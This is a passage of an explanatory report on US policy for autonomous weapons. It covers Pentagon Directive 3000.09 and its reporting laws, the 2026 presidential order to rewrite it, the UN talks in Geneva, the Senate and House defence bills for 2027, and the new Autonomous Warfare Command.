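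Congress then required an annual report, with the first due by 31 December 2025. According to DefenseScoop (2024), it must list the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved under the directive and those that have received waivers, with dates for both, as well as those still under review. The Department may put details in a classified annex, according to *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. A later law requires notice of each waiver, which AGORA says must include the reason, the weapon or technology, and the expected duration.

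So some members of Congress may know the record, but the public does not. In March 2026, almost three months after the first report was due, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed such weapons. In June, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* described the Department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it had applied the directive.

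Outsiders cannot tell whether, since 2022, officials have approved a weapon, refused one or waived a review. They also cannot see the forms on which programmes now have to record why a weapon is exempt. Those forms may matter more than the list of approvals, because most of the disputed decisions are probably about which category a weapon falls into.

### Why an empty record fits both sides

Allen took the record up to 2022 as support for the directive, writing that "perhaps the strongest proof" of the review's rigour was that nobody in the Department had tried to pass it. A critic can use the same fact to argue that the review was irrelevant, because the directive's categories let the services build what they wanted without it.

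One would expect an empty record in either case. Suppose there was a 90% chance of no reviews by 2022 if the process deters weak proposals, and a 95% chance if services avoid it by classifying their weapons as exempt. Someone who began with even odds between the two explanations should end up at about 51 to 49 in favour of avoidance, so they would learn almost nothing from the record.

There are other explanations too. In early 2023, Breaking Defense reported that even the most advanced autonomous projects, such as the Air Force's uncrewed combat aircraft and the Navy's Sea Hunter ship, were still experimental, and the review does not apply at that stage. Any managers who thought the directive was a ban would not have asked for permission. The Deputy Secretary might also have waived the review, although nothing in Horowitz's 2022 statement suggests this.

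More specific evidence could distinguish between these explanations. If the review deters people, the Department's files should contain proposals that a service dropped or redesigned after asking for advice. If services avoid the review, the files should contain exemptions for weapons that are only barely semi-autonomous. There is a little public evidence of the second kind. According to Just Security, the military fields as semi-autonomous some weapons that could run fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep an operator choosing the targets.

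Even that evidence is ambiguous. If a service keeps an operator in charge to avoid the review, the directive has changed how the weapon works, and a critic should count that as a success. That success is fragile because the remaining limit is an instruction to the crew. In an emergency, the Deputy Secretary could waive the review and a commander could lift the instruction, without anyone altering the weapon.

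### What a real prohibition would look like

The usual treaty proposal, like the one Human Rights Watch wants, would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that by their nature lack meaningful human control, and would set rules to keep the rest under such control. Most treaty supporters do not seek a ban on every autonomous weapon, which would be difficult because about 40 militaries have deployed some kind of autonomous weapon since the early 1980s, by the count Horowitz gave Schneider.

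Several weapons would fare differently under the directive and under a treaty of this kind:

| Weapon | 2023 directive | Two-part treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun firing automatically at missiles | Exempt from senior review | Lawful, subject to rules on control |
| Drone that hunts launchers in a small area for forty minutes | Needs senior approval | Probably lawful if the limits are tight enough |
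| Munitions that hunt tanks along a wide front for two days | Need senior approval | Probably unlawful to use in this way |
| Drone that selects individual soldiers by itself | Needs senior approval | Prohibited |
| Drone whose operator selects each soldier | Exempt as semi-autonomous | Outside the bans, because a person selects the target |

The fourth row contains the main disagreement. As Human Rights Watch observes, the directive distinguishes between people and equipment mostly by relaxing the rules for weapons that attack equipment. A drone that selected soldiers as targets would face the same review as one that selected radars.

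In practice the officials might well refuse it today. Horowitz finds it much easier to imagine proving that software can recognise enemy ships or planes than that it can judge whether an individual is a combatant. But that objection weakens as the software improves, whereas a treaty ban would still apply to a drone that made the judgment perfectly. People should therefore prefer the directive's approach if they object to bad targeting, and the ban if they object to a machine choosing whom to kill.

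A treaty ban would still require states to classify weapons. They would have to agree on what "meaningful" control means, and a government could insist that an operator chose the targets of a weapon that mostly chose its own. The treaty also would not bind any state that refused to join. Its advantage over the directive is that it would be a promise to other countries, which a deputy secretary could not waive and the Department could not rewrite.

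### The American alternative and the UN talks

The United States has offered other countries something closer to its own directive. In 2021 it proposed a voluntary code of conduct at the UN talks, which Human Rights Watch says won little support. In November 2023 the State Department published a political declaration of voluntary commitments on the responsible use of military AI and autonomy. The Congressional Research Service counted 58 endorsing states a year later. Horowitz presents the declaration and the directive together as a model for governments writing their own policies. China, Russia, Iran, India and Pakistan had not signed when Bajak wrote in November 2023, so the pledge did not include several of the countries that would most worry an American commander.

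The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to which states also added the ban on blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so any country can block a result. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked governments to start negotiating an agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. Before the November conference in Geneva, seven countries proposed starting those negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

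About 100 countries wanted binding rules within a short time, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters story in The News International, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). On 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

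Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be viewed pessimistically. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse.

The text that experts draw up by 2028 could still contain bans, but the consensus rule lets the United States and Russia remove them. Supporters of bans could instead negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties ban the weapons they cover, and the United States has joined neither.

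## Who can change the directive, and what has Congress put into law?

The Secretary of Defense or the Deputy Secretary can rewrite or cancel Directive 3000.09 at any time, without a vote in Congress. Deputy Secretary Hicks cancelled the 2012 version when she approved the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Congress has passed three laws about the directive, but they only require the Department to report to Congress. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but no new text was public by early December.

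Nobody outside the Department can sue to enforce the directive, because it gives outsiders no legal rights. If a service fielded an autonomous weapon without the senior review, the family of someone the weapon killed could not win a case just by showing that the review was skipped. The Secretary could discipline the people responsible or stop the programme, and Congress could hold hearings or withhold money.

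### The order to rewrite it

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, sets AI policy for the Department, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It replaced the previous administration's memorandum on the same subject. Section 3(a) gave the Secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and it requires a review every year.

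The update is supposed to ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command". It also has to be consistent with the memorandum's general policy, which requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also to test AI rigorously and make sure it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Officials could cite the first requirement to shorten the senior review, or the second to keep it.

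The memorandum doesn't mention human judgment over the use of force. Its accountability section holds commanders responsible for obligations concerning censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. The closest it comes to the directive's standard is "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Read strictly, this requirement would be tougher than the directive's 2023 text. The Army's launcher-hunting drone would fail it, because nobody can monitor the drone once an enemy has jammed its radio link. Read loosely, the requirement would be met if engineers could correct the software between flights.

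The memorandum also treats the directive as an AI policy, although some autonomous weapons, such as the Harpy, don't need AI. If the Department rewrote the directive only around AI, it could set detailed new rules for some autonomous weapons and none for others that do the same job.

### Has the Department issued a new version?

No new version had appeared publicly by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. Just Security described the update as pending in late July. The 2023 version is presumably still in force.

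The Department could have issued a new text without announcing it. The memorandum called for a classified annex, so some of the new policy may never be public. If the Department missed the deadline, only the President can do much about it, because under section 7(c) the memorandum creates no right that a court could enforce.

In the next version, the Department could keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" word for word and still loosen the policy considerably by widening an exemption, replacing one of the three reviewers or letting more officials request a waiver. Those provisions may be a better place to look first than the central phrase.

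The Department limits directives to twelve pages, which gives it a reason to move the review procedure into a separate instruction that an under secretary can normally sign. Changes to the procedure would then no longer need the Deputy Secretary's approval.

Yearly reviews would keep the policy closer to the technology. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology could be outdated six months later. But a weapon that took four years to develop might get its first approval under one version of the policy and face different checks before fielding. The Department would need a rule for such weapons, or programmes would have a reason to seek approval before a stricter version took effect or wait for a looser one.

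### Senator Gallego's questions

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update. Gallego asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June:

1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire that results from software's targeting recommendations?
2. Has the Department assessed whether adversaries want to use incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine American access to allied territory?
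3. How is it balancing rapid adoption against the risk that adversaries will manipulate the weapons?
4. What protects civilians in countries that host American forces?
5. Has the Department briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory, and how often?
6. Who is working on reducing civilian harm from these weapons, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group have its own staff for this?

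The first and last questions go beyond the 2023 directive because they also cover software that only recommends targets. The fifth also goes beyond it because the directive's approval process does not involve the countries where a weapon will operate.

Gallego had not heard back when NOTUS spoke to him the following week, before his deadline. No later answer appears to be public. An official's "always in the loop" assurance to NOTUS addressed none of the six questions.

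Horowitz told NOTUS that the update worried him less because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. He saw a better opportunity in Congress, which could pass a law that "enshrines the centrality of the human" in decisions to use force.

His confidence about reliability is reasonable, since a new directive won't make commanders want unreliable weapons. But a reliable weapon can still leave people very little to decide, so the armed forces' interest in reliability doesn't address every worry about the rewrite. That may be why Horowitz wants the law to deal with the human role.

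### Three laws about reporting

Congress has used its annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, to make the Department report on the directive. It passed a provision in each of three consecutive years:

| Fiscal year and section | What the Department must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, section 251 | Notify the defence committees of any change to the directive, with a description and the reasons | Within 30 days after the change |
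| 2025, section 1066 | Report on lethal autonomous weapons that officials have approved, those with waivers and those under review | Every year from 31 December 2025 to 31 December 2029 |
| 2026, section 1061 | Notify the defence committees of each waiver | Within 30 days |

Section 251 doesn't let Congress block a change or comment on it beforehand. If Hegseth had signed a new directive on 3 September, he could lawfully have waited until 3 October to tell the committees, and the section would not have required him to tell the public. The section applies to changes to the directive itself, so if the Department moved the review procedure into a separate instruction, it could argue that later changes to that instruction needed no notice.

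The yearly list required by the 2025 law leaves out exempt weapons. A committee would have to ask separately for the forms that record each exemption to check whether the services were classifying weapons correctly.

The 2026 law requires the Department to report waivers sooner. Under the 2025 law alone, the Department could have granted a waiver on 1 January and not reported it until 31 December. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* says each notice must give the waiver's expected duration, so the Department must at least choose a period and defend it, which the directive does not require. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* describes the provision as an amendment to the 2025 law that also covers legal reviews.

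In a war, a unit could still receive a shipment of cheap attack drones under a waiver and use them all within thirty days, before the committees heard about it. The notice would help Congress decide whether to stop the next shipment.

### The Senate's proposal for 2027

The defence bill for fiscal year 2027 could go much further. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version on 10 June 2026, five days after Trump ordered the rewrite. The vote was 18 to 9, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Senator Roger Wicker, a Republican, reported the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) to the full Senate on 15 June.

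The provisions on autonomous weapons came largely from a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Arms Control Association reports that the Republican majority accepted them into the committee's base text. Parts came from another Democrat, Mark Kelly, who wanted to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The committee also urged the Department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

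The Senate committee's text would require the Department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This is stronger than the directive's central sentence, which requires designers to *allow* such judgment, because it would make the Department responsible for whether operators actually exercise it.

The text would also require weapons to be designed and used so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". That phrase is hard to apply. In the two-day tank hunt, a superior could hold the commander accountable afterwards for a mistake the commander had no way to prevent.

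NOTUS reported that the bill does not detail what human judgment would look like, while the Arms Control Association considers it an attempt to elaborate on the principle. Both are right, because the bill describes the equipment people need without specifying how much judgment is enough. The weapons it covers would need:

- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene or to end an attack
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
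- adequate monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets

Some of these requirements could be stricter than anything in the 2023 text. For example, if an enemy jams the link to the Army's launcher-hunting drone, the operator can no longer supervise it or take manual control. If the bill required those abilities throughout the flight, the drone would have to break off whenever it lost contact, and the Army would lose much of the benefit of making it autonomous. The drone might comply if supervision before the jamming were enough and an automatic stop at forty minutes counted as a way to end the attack.

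Record-keeping would also be difficult. A drone that dives into its target destroys its own memory, so it would have to transmit a record of why it selected that target before impact, and jamming could prevent that too.

The committee would write the directive's senior review into law and set criteria for testing. It would also assign the operational testing office to check that weapons work against adaptive enemies. The Pentagon had proposed that year to cut the office's budget by two thirds, on top of the 2025 staff cuts, which could leave it with too few people to do the checks.

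The bill would also ban using AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This would turn an existing policy commitment into law. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons.

### Why near misses matter

The Senate committee also wanted a central record of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This may be its most practical proposal, because serious mistakes are rare enough that testers may see none before a weapon is used in war, while near misses are usually more common.

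Suppose a drone attacks the wrong vehicle on 1 flight in 1,000 and nearly does so on 1 in 100. Over 300 flights, the chances of seeing at least one of each are:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26% for a wrong attack

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95% for a near miss

The Army would probably see the warning before the accident if operators reported it and someone acted on it. Reporting alone is not enough, since exercises had exposed Patriot's identification problem well before the 2003 shootings. A central record would at least let people outside the programme see such a pattern, and they may be less inclined to explain it away.

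Wilbanks and Chappell's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) found important gaps in the Senate's measures for protecting civilians. In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include robust guardrails in the final bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

### The House version and the final text

The House Armed Services Committee approved a shorter version on 5 June, the day Trump signed his memorandum. According to the Arms Control Association, it required the Department to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but it was less specific and gave the Department more discretion.

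The House was more ambitious about software. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the Department would have to write or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. This includes operational planning, finding targets and choosing weapons for them. That description clearly fits the Maven Smart System. But the House would leave it to the Department to decide what the guidelines require.

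The 8 December version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) appears to be the text that House and Senate negotiators agreed on. It provides for a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a negotiated bill. The bill's number was still blank, so it was not yet law.

The sections on procurement, research and testing include standards for networked autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones, and autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. None of their headings mentions human judgment. The negotiators may still have kept the Senate's wording in a later part of the defence act, among the general provisions, where Congress put its last two provisions on the directive. On 8 December, "appropriate levels of human judgment" was still a standard the Department had set for itself.

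### What changes when an undefined phrase becomes law?

The main effect would be to stop the Department from removing the phrase without a repeal by Congress. The same would apply to the senior review, although much would depend on the drafting. If Congress wrote the three approvals into the statute without a waiver, the Deputy Secretary could not lift them in an emergency. If it merely required the Department to follow "Directive 3000.09 or any successor", the Department could still change the substance by issuing a new directive.

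Putting the phrase into law would not make it any clearer. The officials who now decide what "appropriate" means would still make the first decision, and Congress would have endorsed a term that critics have called vague since 2012. Courts could interpret the law only if someone with a right to sue brought a case, and few people could sue over a weapon's design. Such a law would therefore probably not lead to the many published decisions that make "reasonable care" predictable.

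Congress would still gain leverage from a statute. Now, a senator who thinks a weapon leaves people too little judgment can complain that the Department has misapplied its own policy. Under a statute, the senator could argue that the Department was breaking the law and ask government auditors to examine its compliance. The Department's lawyers would also have to take the standard more seriously, because advising a client to break a statute is a much graver matter than advising it to depart from its own policy.

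If the Senate's wording became law, it could have a large effect on contracts. Using a covered weapon without an appropriate level of human judgment would be unlawful, so a supplier that had accepted "any lawful use" of its AI, the term Anthropic refused, could argue that its contract did not permit such a use. The supplier would still have to show that the level of judgment was too low, which is difficult without a definition of "appropriate".

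The more specific requirements would probably change behaviour more than the central phrase. An official can defend almost any design as allowing "appropriate" judgment, but would find it much harder to defend a weapon that keeps no record of why it selected a target when the law requires one. However, specific rules become outdated sooner, and Congress is slower than the Department to correct a rule that works badly. It would make sense to put the requirements for records and incident reports into law and leave technical details, such as data formats, to the directive.

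### Who would apply the directive to a command for drones?

The Department is reorganising the people who buy and use these weapons while it rewrites the policy. In July 2026, Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for offensive and defensive unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September, he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

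The new command is supposed to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters with "service-like authorities". Its planners set out a schedule in a 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). They want to discuss the command's powers with Congress by 31 December, send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command operating by 1 October 2027.

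A new combatant command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee described its own bill as permitting a robotic and autonomous systems command, although the Arms Control Association read the text as requiring one. Under the memo, if Congress does not act, the Secretary would "delegate available authorities as necessary". The Department might therefore set up much of the organisation without a new law or any conditions Congress would have attached.

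Under the 2023 directive, the military departments develop and test weapons, and combatant commanders answer for how their forces use them. A command with service-like powers might do both. There is a precedent in Special Operations Command, which buys some of the equipment it uses.

Suppose the new command buys a drone that defends uncrewed boats and classifies it as exempt. Its own staff would record the reasons for the exemption, judge whether the design allowed enough human judgment and decide how to use the drone. If a fleet commander borrowed it, they would have to keep its use within the exemption but would rely on the new command's account of what the drone could do. The update to the directive should specify who is responsible in each case. Otherwise, each headquarters could reasonably assume that the other had checked.

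The three officials would still be outside the command, and under the 2023 rules they could refuse a weapon that needs senior approval. They would also need evidence produced at least partly outside the command. PolicyRisk, a service that summarises bills, reports that the Senate version would make the new commander the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems. If that summary is accurate, the officer under pressure to deliver drones quickly would also run the trials that show whether they work. The operational testing office could check those trials if it had enough staff.
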